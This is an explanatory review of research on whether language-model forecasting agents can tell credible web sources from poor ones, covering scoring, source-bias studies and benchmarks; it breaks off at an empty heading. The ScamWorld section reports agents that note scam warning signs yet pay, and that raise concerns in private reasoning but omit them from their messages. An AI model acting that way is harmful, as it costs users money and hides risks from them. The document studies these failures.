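# Whether language-model agents can tell credible forecasting sources from poor ones when they search the web

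## What makes a source credible when the question is about the future?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by gathering evidence and reasoning about it, rather than by fitting a statistical model to a series of numbers. Until recently only people did this, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it too. Asked whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March, a model can search the web, read some pages and answer with a percentage. The quality of its forecast depends partly on which pages it reads and how much it trusts them. Search results mix election returns and company filings with newspaper stories, anonymous blogs and betting-exchange prices, without showing which are credible.

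### From question to probability

A forecasting agent is a language model that decides for itself what to search for and read before it answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this process as a loop. The agent starts from the question, takes an action such as a search query, adds the result to what it already has, and uses that to choose its next action. It repeats this until it issues a forecast. The limiting case is a model that answers without searching. An agent with more freedom has more decisions to make, and the survey lists among them whether sources are valid, which tools to use and when to stop.

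Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, write the path of a single agent as

q → E₁ → E₂ → … → Eₙ → p

where q is the question, each E is a batch of evidence and p is the final probability. Each search depends on what the earlier ones returned, so a misleading page near the start can bend everything after it. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, sends several agents down this path independently, because a single run is unstable: an agent misses a key fact, or it anchors on a wrong base rate (that is, it stays too close to a first figure for how often such events happen). A supervising agent then reads the reasoning of all of them, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. A last statistical step pushes the number away from 50%, since language models tend to hedge towards the middle.

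Some systems separate reading from forecasting. In *Hindcast* (2026), a test that replays past prediction markets, a research stage searches an archive of Reddit posts and writes an evidence report, and a second stage turns the report into a probability. The simplest bots separate the two further. Metaculus, a website where people and programs compete at forecasting, has published the full prompt of its in-house bots. The prompt contains the question, background, the rules that will decide the outcome, the date, and many paragraphs of news summary from a "research assistant", which for the best-placed of these bots was a news service called AskNews. The model must write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and one scenario each for No and Yes, then give a percentage. It never sees the original articles. The news service does any judging of sources, so such a bot is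 not strictly an agent, though it competes in the same tournaments.

A full agent can consult hundreds of sources for one forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes asking an agent from the company FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. The outcome won't be known before 2040, and 212 sources are too many for a reader to check by hand.

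### How accurate agents now are

Metaculus runs the most direct comparison with people. Developers enter bots in a seasonal tournament, and a team of hand-picked human forecasters, the Pros, answers some of the same questions. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts so bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led the ten best bots by 20.03 points per question, on a scale where zero means the two teams did equally well. By spring 2026 the lead had fallen to 1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 in the summer round, with a p-value of 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The Pros may still be slightly better, but the sample is too small to tell.

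That near-parity comes from pooling the best bots' forecasts. In the individual ranking, four of the ten Pros finished above every bot, down from nine in spring, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the Pros by 12.08 points. Most agents that a member of the public might use are probably in that larger group.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several AI systems became statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the rare people who consistently beat the average of a crowd, on the institute's own benchmark. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to extrapolate their current performance. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. They looked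 weaker on conditional questions (if one party wins, what happens to the economy?) in tests from about a year earlier.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from judging sources well, because tournament scores measure only the final forecast. A system can make a good forecast by averaging many runs, or by knowing how often similar events happen, while misjudging a fair amount of what it reads.

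### Why fact-checking is a poor guide

A fact-checker compares a claim with evidence that already exists. In May 2026 there were reports of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection, on a cruise ship, and anyone who doubted them could check with the health authorities and the ship's operator. But no document at that time could show whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic before the end of the year. Two careful writers could have known all the same relevant facts and still disagreed about that, without either making an error that an editor could catch.

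A source can be credible on a question about the future if it has a record of accurate forecasts. It can also be credible if it reports first-hand the facts on which the outcome depends, even without making a forecast, or if it combines the views of many informed people, so that their separate errors partly cancel.

A source's general reputation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. A good newspaper checks that it has quoted an analyst's prediction of a pandemic correctly, but that check has no bearing on whether the analyst is good at predicting pandemics. A professional title isn't enough either. Alur and colleagues, summing up three decades of research, note that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that skill in one domain does not necessarily carry over to another. Even a strong forecasting record is not a reliable guide on every subject.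 In his November essay, Alexander describes AI progress as a subject where the usual methods fail. He gives the example of top forecasters, human and machine, who in the summer of 2026 saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. AI did solve one, and although a single 5% event coming true proves little, he sees the same underestimate every year.

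Judging forecasting sources is difficult for a language model because the usual signs of a reliable page, such as an established publisher, a named author and a sober tone, appear on many pages with worthless forecasts and are missing from some of the best sources. A prediction market page, for example, may contain little more than a question, a price and a chart.

### Four kinds of source for one question

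The hantavirus question shows what an agent would meet.

Primary data come directly from whoever produces them, in this case the WHO's own case counts and statements. They are the most reliable evidence available, but they contain no probability, so the agent must infer one. They can also be hard to reach. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) mentions an agent made by Preseen, a company de Neufville works with. The agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board and, for another question, followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville also says that agents cannot read some pages that people can, and that JavaScript is a particular obstacle. An agent that cannot open the official figures may rely on someone else's account of them.

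Reporting is journalists' account of events, such as a news story about the outbreak on the ship. It is quick and often accurate about what has happened, but it can mislead a forecaster because journalists select what to cover, and they mostly skip the weeks in which an outbreak fades.

Individual opinions include a virologist's column, a blog post predicting the next pandemic, and an analyst's quote in a news story. Their value depends almost entirely on the forecaster's track record, which few pages provide.

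A forecast aggregator combines many people's forecasts into one number. The best-known kind is the prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events. Other kinds include betting odds and Metaculus's community forecast, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, traders on the market Polymarket at first put the chance of the WHO declaring a hantavirus pandemic in 2026 at 19%. The figure fell to 5% after the first shock, with about $14 million traded.

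A single page often mixes these kinds. The magazine article is reporting, and the 5% inside it comes from an aggregator. An agent that reads the article months later gets an accurate record of an old price, even though the current one is a click away. The same article gives a 7% figure from Kalshi, a competing exchange, for the WHO declaring hantavirus a public-health emergency of international concern. The two figures are for different events with different rules, but a hurried reader or summarizer could easily average them. An agent therefore has to judge each claim on a page, together with its date and exact wording, and the publisher's standing helps with only part of that.

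### How a price becomes a probability

A contract on a prediction market typically pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the Yes contract on a hantavirus pandemic costs 5 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 12% expects an average payout of 12 cents per contract, so they buy, which pushes the price up. A trader who believes the chance is 1% sells, or buys the No contract, which pushes the price down. The price settles when neither side sees enough profit to keep trading. If it settles at 5 cents, observers read that as a 5% chance. Because traders can make or lose money, people with good information have a reason to trade and others have some reason to stay out.

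A market price is only an approximation of traders' average belief, and the two can differ when traders disagree, a caveat that the economist Charles Manski raised in 2006 and that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of language models and market prices, cites. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum, on Yes if they think the event is likelier than the price implies and on No otherwise. At a price of 10 cents, a dollar buys ten Yes contracts or about 1.1 No contracts, which sell for 90 cents each. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so the market balances when one trader in ten bets on Yes. The average belief could then be about 1%, if the Yes traders are barely above 10% and the others are at zero, or about 19%, if the Yes traders are certain and the others are just under 10%.

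So theory alone does not justify reading a price of 10 cents as a 10% probability. The better argument is that such forecasts have matched outcomes in the past. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues examined about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, across twelve subject areas. They found that events with a forecast probability of p% occurred about p% of the time, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, adds that this agreement appears early, while information is still scarce. The finding is about averages, so forecasts could still be systematically wrong in particular subjects, and a particular price could still be manipulated.

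### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. Calibration is desirable but not sufficient. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) gives an example from sports. In a league without draws, a forecaster who gives every team a 50% chance in every game is perfectly calibrated, because half of all teams win, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which ones. A forecaster who names each winner with total certainty and is wrong about 1% of games is slightly miscalibrated but far more useful.

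The Brier score registers the difference. For one forecast it is the squared gap between the probability f and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (f − outcome)²

A forecaster's score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. The 50% forecaster scores 0.25 on every game. The confident forecaster scores 0 on 99 of every 100 games and 1 on the other, for an average of 0.01.

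Real differences in accuracy between forecasting sources can be small. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 American elections from the day before the vote. The company's superforecasters had an average squared error of 0.086, and Polymarket's prices had 0.101. These averages assume that Mary Peltola won Alaska, where the count was unfinished. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance, for an error of (0.52 − 1)² = 0.23, and the market gave him 43%, for 0.32. Good Judgment sells forecasts and chose to publish this comparison, and 16 races in one country on one night are weak evidence that either source is better in general.

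The score also puts a price on trusting the wrong source. Take an event whose true chance is 0.10. An agent that forecasts f will score (f − 1)² one time in ten and f² nine times in ten, so its expected score is

0.10(1 − f)² + 0.90f² = (f − 0.10)² + 0.09

No source can remove the 0.09, because the event is uncertain. The squared term is the penalty for being wrong about the chance. Suppose the agent finds two forecasts, 0.10 on an accurate prediction market and 0.60 on a blog.

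| What the agent does | Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the market | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Averages market and blog | 0.35 | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.1525 |
| Follows the blog | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Averaging the two forecasts gives an expected score about 70% worse than the market's. If the blog gets a share w of the weight and the market gets the rest, the avoidable part of the score is 0.25w². A slightly credulous agent that gives the blog a tenth of the weight adds only 0.0025 to its expected score, while an agent that treats the two sources as equals adds 0.0625, twenty-five times as much.

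The third column of the table shows why a single outcome is nearly worthless as a test of which source to trust. The event happens one time in ten, and when it does, the agent that follows the blog looks better than the one that follows the market. It takes about 23 independent questions of this kind to separate the averaging agent from the one that follows the market, if the difference in mean score must be twice its standard error. Few blogs, columnists or quoted analysts have published that many forecasts precise enough to score.

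### Recognising, seeking and weighing

The agent in the example can go wrong in several places, and each calls for a different ability. It needs to recognise which of the sources it has found are reliable, seek better sources that the search has not yet returned, and weigh each source so that it changes the final probability as much as it should.

An agent's first search might return the blog and nothing else of use. The agent correctly notes that the author is anonymous, has no record and offers no argument for 0.60. It then stops searching and lowers the blog's number to 0.40 because it has no other figure to start from. Its expected score is 0.18. The agent recognised the poor source but never looked for the market, and its forecast moved less than halfway from the blog's number to the right one.

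A second agent does look, and it finds the market. It writes that a price backed by many traders is better evidence than one blogger's hunch, but then forecasts 0.35, halfway between the two. It sought and recognised the better source but failed to weigh it properly. Similar failures may be common. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by August 2026 scored worse than that price.

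A third agent also opens both pages and answers 0.35, but it does so because it sees no difference in quality between them. Giving the pages equal weight is sensible given that belief, so its mistake is in failing to recognise which source is better. A fourth agent reads nothing and estimates a chance of about 0.10 from how rare such events are. It gets the best expected score of all the agents without using any of the three abilities.

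An investigator who sees only the final probability cannot distinguish the second agent from the third, or the fourth from an agent that found the market and rightly trusted it. The investigator has to look at the trace, the record of the agent's searches, page reads and reasoning on one question. The searches and page reads show directly what the agent did, so seeking is the easiest of the three to observe. The written reasoning is weaker evidence. Xu and colleagues warn that an agent can produce a coherent trace whose steps do not support its conclusion, so a blog may still affect the forecast even if the agent dismisses it in writing. An experimenter can test for this by running the same question with and without the blog and comparing the two probabilities.

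## Can language models tell reliable publishers from unreliable ones when asked?

The most direct way to test whether a language model recognises a poor source is to ask it to rate one. Researchers have mostly done this with news sites, because professional raters have already graded thousands of them and the models' ratings can be compared with theirs. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2024) audited eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models could rate most outlets, though the larger ones more often declined to rate an outlet because they lacked information.

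*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with six models and also examined the reasons they gave. Each model read the text of a news site's homepage, labelled the site reliable or unreliable, guessed its political leaning and listed keywords to justify the label. The prompt did not define reliability. NewsGuard, a company whose analysts assess editorial standards, transparency and factual accuracy, had rated all 2,286 English-language sites. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a rating website, had also graded 916 of them as high, medium or low credibility. The models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and newer models have since replaced these three.

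### Agreement with the expert raters

The six models each identified between 85 and 97% of the sites that NewsGuard rates as unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini classified 32% as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. Compared with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), the models were often over 90% accurate on sites with high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick rejected about three quarters of the sites with medium credibility.

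False alarms would matter more on the open web than in this sample, where almost half the sites were unreliable. Suppose one in ten of the pages an agent opens comes from an unreliable publisher. A model that catches 95% of unreliable publishers and wrongly flags 32% of reliable ones would flag about 38 of every 100 pages, and 29 of those would come from reliable publishers. An agent that threw out every flagged page would lose nearly a third of its good evidence to remove nine or ten bad pages.

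Among sites that NewsGuard rates as reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues suspect that extremist rhetoric and misinformation often occur together in the training text, so that a reliable conservative outlet can resemble a conspiracy site in its vocabulary. Consistent with this explanation, "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were prominent among the keywords that models picked from the homepages of sites they called unreliable, while "local news" was common for sites they called reliable. However, the keywords are a model's own account of its decision, which may differ from what produced the label. An agent with this bias could get a question about a Republican primary wrong, because some of the best reporting may come from outlets it wrongly rejects.

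In a further test the models saw only a site's web address. Loru and colleagues scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini scored 0.78 from the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79. The models can therefore reach most of their agreement with the experts without reading anything on the site. A model can do this if its training data contained the outlet's name along with what people say about it. An agent is right to use an outlet's reputation, but reputation doesn't help it judge a blog that started last month.

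### What the ratings leave out

*Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), an earlier version of the study, compares a model with ordinary readers. Fifty volunteers in Rome each judged six Italian news sites from a set of 31. They first chose and ranked five criteria from a list of six, then browsed each homepage and up to two articles under a time limit. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The agents agreed less with NewsGuard than the models had on English homepages, but the volunteers' verdicts showed no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected about 80% of the sites that the volunteers considered reliable.

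The agents and the volunteers both ranked factual accuracy first. After that, the agents favoured transparency about ownership, which professional fact-checkers also look for, while the volunteers gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues conclude that people reason about content while models rely on statistical association. The rankings alone can't establish this, because very different processes could produce the same ranking.

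The remaining two criteria were named authors and diversity of perspective. None of the six covers whether the site's past predictions came true. A model that agrees with NewsGuard can identify publishers that are careful about facts. That ability helps a forecasting agent find out what has already happened, such as how many cases a health ministry has reported, but it helps very little in deciding whose probability to believe.

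*Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, uses MBFC's ratings as its benchmark but describes them as contested and centred on the English-speaking world. It treats a match with MBFC as agreement with one professional standard. A model could match that standard closely and still misjudge the Amharic or Vatican sources that some forecasting questions require.

There is some evidence that models can judge single stories, not only whole publishers. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three models rated the credibility of individual items from 1 to 7, and all three rated credible news higher than fact-checked misinformation in every topic. This result compares groups of items, so many individual false stories could still have scored well. The paper also tests how misinformation sways two of the three models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

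### The same text under another name

If a model has learned publishers' reputations, the name on a page may affect its choices even when nobody asks about the publisher. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested twelve models for this effect. They gave each model two news stories with the same meaning, attributed to different outlets, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position. They ran the same test with research papers and journals, and with products and online shops.

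Most of the larger models had strong preferences among sources, and these were similar across models. The preferences also varied sensibly with the subject. The New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health but only 19% when they were about computer vision. Preferring one source may not be a bias, because when two stories say the same thing, the outlet's name is the only remaining evidence of which one met higher standards.

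Some other preferences are harder to justify. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name but in only 53% under its X handle. An agent could easily fail to recognise a skilled forecaster's posts under an unfamiliar handle in the same way. Some models favoured sources with more followers, while others favoured sources with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favour fewer followers when asked directly but more when choosing between stories. Models also treated a source's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave the founding year or the number of years since.

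Khan and colleagues then had models choose one of three real news articles on the same event, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning, using coverage of 3,855 events from the website AllSides. Hiding the outlets' names or swapping them between articles changed the choices substantially. Models still selected a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling models not to favour any source did little to reduce the effect and sometimes increased it. However, models did follow instructions about what to look for. When choosing between Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price.

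More recent agents behave similarly when they run their own searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They identified which sites each model preferred by comparing results that met the same user requirements. They then examined pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement and the agent chose exactly one of the two. The agent chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median) when that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the model tended to avoid. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result only 2% of the time.

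Those results could differ in unmeasured ways, so the researchers also swapped the site labels while keeping each item's text the same. Every model chose items with a preferred label more often in every domain, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 3 to 24 for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the gaps were 27, 20 and 14 points.

Part of the explanation seems to be that agents use a site's reputation in place of missing facts. Some agents justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same price to both products, the preferred site's share fell by 3 to 28 points in all five models they tested. Telling the models that the site had no relation to the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap cut the preferred site's share by 7 to 23 points. None of these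 tasks involved forecasts, but an agent that finds a prediction without its author's track record may likewise rely on the publisher's general reputation.

Repeating a claim can override even a language model's strong preference for one kind of source over another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a fictional person's date of birth. The sources were also fictional, so the models could not have learned their reputations. In general, the models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social-media users. But when the researchers printed a social-media user's table twice, all the models switched from the government's version to the user's. Repeating the table shifted the models' answers by about 30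 points on average. When two different users shared a single table, the models still chose the government's version. Their answers therefore depended mostly on the repeated text and little on the number of people supporting a claim. An instruction to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

This matters for an agent that reads several copies of the same wire story or analyst's prediction. The models in the Schuster experiment answered without written reasoning and were smaller and older than the best current ones, so the effect could be weaker in a modern agent.

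Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting facts. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the model favoured the same source in both tests, but more strongly when asked directly. In 38, it favoured different sources in the two tests.

### When the source's record is known

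A forecasting agent most needs to judge a source by how often it has been right. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, come closest to testing this. In each of their scenarios, two observers give conflicting reports about something like a schedule or an object's location, and the prompt states how often each observer's earlier reports turned out to be correct. In one request the model must identify the observer with the better record. In a separate request it must choose which report to support. The researchers then exchange the two records, leave everything else alone, and measure the effect as

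effect = P(choose B | B has the better record) − P(choose B | A has the better record)

where B is the state that the second observer reports. An effect of 100 percentage points means that the model always follows the better record. An effect of 0 means that the records make no difference.

| Model | Identifies the better record (%) | Effect of exchanging the records (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 |
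| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5 | 0.0 |

All six models can identify which observer has been right more often, but two hardly use that information. GPT-5.4 gives much more weight to whether reports rest on independent evidence, which is also a good reason to believe them. The disputed question in the scenarios has no correct answer, so the figures measure what influences a model, not how often it is right.

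Even GPT-6 Sol's result doesn't show that it would weigh sources well in a forecast, because the test only requires picking a source, and a forecaster must also estimate how likely that source is to be right. Suppose two independent sources disagree about a yes-or-no fact that starts at even odds, and one has been right 90% of the time and the other 60%. The chance that the better source is right is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86%. If the records are 60% and 55%, the chance is only about 55%. A model that always sides with the better record gets the maximum score in both cases, but a forecaster who answered 86% in both would be badly overconfident in the second.

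*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested how a source's stated accuracy affects whether models adopt its wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. When the prompt described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, Gemma adopted the wrong answer in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, respectively. GPT-5.4's rate stayed between 7% and 10%, consistent with its small response to sources' records in the work of Zhang and colleagues. Qwen's rate stayed between 26% and 28%. GPT-5.4's small response may be harmless if it already knew the answers, but it cannot already know the answer to a question about the future.

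### Recognising a scam and stopping

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between judging a page on request and acting on that judgement. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, investment platforms and rental listings, so that agents could use them without sending anyone real money. An agent starts on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a product or activating an investment plan, and some sign of the fraud is visible before the last step. The agent counts as deceived if it completes that step by paying, entering a password or granting access. In a separate run, the researchers ask the same model to look around the site and decide whether it is a scam. On 53 legitimate sites, each of the six models completed at least 94% of its tasks.

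| Model | Deceived during a task (%) | Scams identified when asked (%) | Legitimate sites called scams when asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11 | 96 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18 | 88 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18 | 100 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 23 | 99 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 | 99 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35 | 98 | 6 |

When asked directly, the models identified 97% of the scams, and 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. Their answers were a poor guide to which model would be safest. Claude Haiku 5.5 identified the fewest scams when asked, but during tasks it fell for about half as many as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had identified nearly all of them.

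When asked directly, the models could tell that something was wrong with a site more easily than they could say what it was. In a subset of 80 sites, every model pointed to fake trust signals, such as invented reviews and security seals, on most sites, but the models identified how the site took people's money on only 33 to 51% of them. A forecasting agent with the same weakness might notice that a page is promotional without working out which of its figures to distrust.

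In 45% of the runs where the agent was deceived, it mentioned a specific risk on the site and then went ahead. One agent, asked to invest $100, repeated the site's offer of up to 2.5% a day and confirmed the payment. Compounded for a year, that rate would turn $100 into more than $800,000. When agents explained why they went ahead despite a concern, they cited the user's request about nine times in ten. Agents visited an about, terms, reviews or contact page before paying in only 13 of the 492 deceived runs. Wu and colleagues also let two of the models consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 runs.

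Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites may be scams, cut deception by 24 points across the three models that received it, while completed tasks on legitimate sites fell by 3 points. So these models had much of the ability they needed, but often did not use it until the request raised the possibility of fraud. The question in the assessment run also raises that possibility, which is one reason scores there were high.

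There are reasons to doubt that the same gap would appear in forecasting. When users asked agents to buy something, the agents used the request to excuse the warning signs they saw. An agent asked for a probability doesn't have to accept any particular page, and comparing sources is part of its task. ScamWorld also mostly tested agents built on developers' smaller, cheaper models, and it made the warning signs easier to find than they would be on many real sites.

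In other respects forecasting is harder. An agent must either make a payment or stop, but a doubtful page can shift its forecast by a few points without the agent ever deciding to trust the page. The agent's messages may give no sign of this. In ScamWorld, deceived agents often raised a concern in their private reasoning but left it out of the messages they wrote as they acted.

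## What sources do agents choose when they research a forecast?

In most of the experiments on recognising sources, researchers chose the sources and gave them to the model. A forecasting agent chooses its own, and researchers could in principle check its trace to see whether it discarded the low-quality pages it found and whether it consulted a prediction market or another forecast aggregator.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored forecasting agents' traces in this way, so the evidence is indirect. Researchers have graded the sources that agents planned to use, counted how many of the articles they used were relevant, and compared forecasts based on different research.

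There is also one audit of a live product, Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI Is Feeding Users Fabricated Information*, which examines the sources behind Polymarket's AI-written summaries. The summaries explain prediction markets and do not forecast. The audit found more than a thousand citations of news-pravda.com, a network of fringe websites. Dozens of those links were labeled with the names of other outlets, such as Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. One summary credited the Financial Times but stated as fact something the newspaper had reported with hedges. The summary appears to have drawn on a site called Pravda Trump, which had dropped the hedges. Part of the fault may lie in the search results, which came from Linkup, a company that sells web search to AI developers. The citation count does not give an error rate, but an agent that opens a Polymarket page to check a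 price could also pick up a false summary.

### Research plans

*FutureX* (2025), a benchmark of questions whose outcomes are not yet known, includes the most direct look at which sources agents plan to use. Its researchers ran an open-source agent, SmolAgent, on several language models. SmolAgent writes a plan before it searches and stores it in memory, which the researchers could read for SmolAgent but not for commercial agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each plan from 0 to 10 for source reliability, coverage and feasibility.

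The published examples all concern one question, the price that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach between July 21 and 27, 2025.

| Model that wrote the plan | Sources in the quoted part of the plan | Source reliability (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bloomberg, CoinDesk, Messari, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | Derivatives markets such as Deribit and CME | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Price-data sites, the Ethereum Foundation, crypto news, analysts' reports | 8 |
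| Qwen3-32B | Reuters, Bloomberg and CoinDesk, or Reddit and X | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Crypto news sites and financial reports, none named | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Expert forecasts, with no indication of where to find them | 1 |

The low scores are reasonable, because an agent that plans to look for "expert opinions" without saying whose will read whatever the search engine ranks first. The order at the top is more doubtful. GPT-4.1 planned to look up options and futures prices, from which a forecaster can work out a probability, but the judge gave a higher score to a list of respected news outlets and banks. The score therefore seems to reflect general reputation more than forecasting value. The judge model had also written the winning plan. The researchers hid the models' names, but a model may still give higher scores to writing that resembles its own.

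An agent that plans to use good sources may not read them. DeepSeek-V3 earned an 8 for naming respectable sources in a plan, but the plan's last step was its final answer, and the judge gave that step 0 for actionability. If the agent stopped there, it never opened any of the sources it had named.

The researchers next used a regression to estimate how each forecast's score related to the three plan ratings, the number of times the agent used a tool, and two measures of how much text it had accumulated. Source reliability, coverage and tool use had the strongest positive associations with the score. Together, the six factors accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.518). The share due to source reliability alone could be much smaller.

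The association also does not establish that better sources caused better forecasts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the best plans and were also among the strongest models tested, so general ability could explain both the better sources and the better forecasts. The regression covers only the two easier of the benchmark's four levels, where the agent chooses from a list of possible answers. On those levels, Doubao-Seed1.6-Thinking, which could not search, beat several agents that could. Source choice may matter more on questions that require research, but SmolAgent did too poorly on the harder levels for the researchers to include them in the regression. Newer models have since replaced all six models that wrote the plans.

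Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, object that most agents collect evidence, discuss it in prose and then attach a number that nobody can trace back to a source. Their own agent must follow a plan. After a brief look at the question, it chooses a method of calculation and lists the inputs it needs. If the question is whether a share price will pass some threshold, it looks for prices and options data on a site such as Yahoo Finance, or for earnings on the company's own pages. It then adjusts the result for any news that the calculation leaves out, and records the size of each adjustment.

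On Polymarket questions that resolved in April and May 2026, this procedure lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score to 0.123, from 0.134 for an ordinary search agent running on the same model. The procedure changes both how the agent reads and how it calculates, so better sources can account for only part of the gain. Its reports list which figures the agent used and what it did with them, and a direct study of source choice would need records like these.

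### How many of the sources were relevant?

Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, score the articles that agents actually use. They collected 345 questions with known outcomes and a store of 14,141 dated articles. For each question the agent receives an earlier date as "today" and can search only the articles published before it. A separate AI agent, which knows the outcome, gathers the articles that help explain how it came about. These form the reference set. Source precision is then

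source precision = (agent's sources that are in the reference set) / (all of the agent's sources)

An agent that uses ten articles, six of them in the reference set, scores 60%.

The main comparison used 120 of the questions and six models, excluding a question for any model whose training data might already have covered it. Agents that could search drew an average of 62.9% of their sources from the reference set, ranging from 58.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. Searching still raised the models' accuracy from 58.7% to 68.8%.

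Precision did not reliably predict which forecasts would be right. Among agents that only searched and answered, it averaged 63.7% for correct forecasts and 61.5% for incorrect ones. When agents also had to draw a graph of the causes behind the outcome, the gap widened to 62.6% against 48.0%, but it varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's precision was 74.4% when it was right and 45.3% when it was wrong, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's was slightly lower when it was right (56.4% against 60.0%), though it had only 21 wrong forecasts. Some questions may be easier both to research and to answer, which would produce a gap even if sources had no effect on accuracy.

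The reference set also has weaknesses. The benchmark matches exact articles, so an agent that reads a wire story on one site gets no credit if the reference set holds the same story from another. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked in the timelines that the AI agent built with hindsight. They rejected 23% for factual errors, most often because the cited article did not support the event.

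A relevant article can also be unreliable. An article is included in the reference set because it documents something that affected the outcome, but it may also contain a worthless prediction. Because the agents searched a closed store, the scores also do not measure whether they would have looked up a current market price on the open web.

### What did the agent miss?

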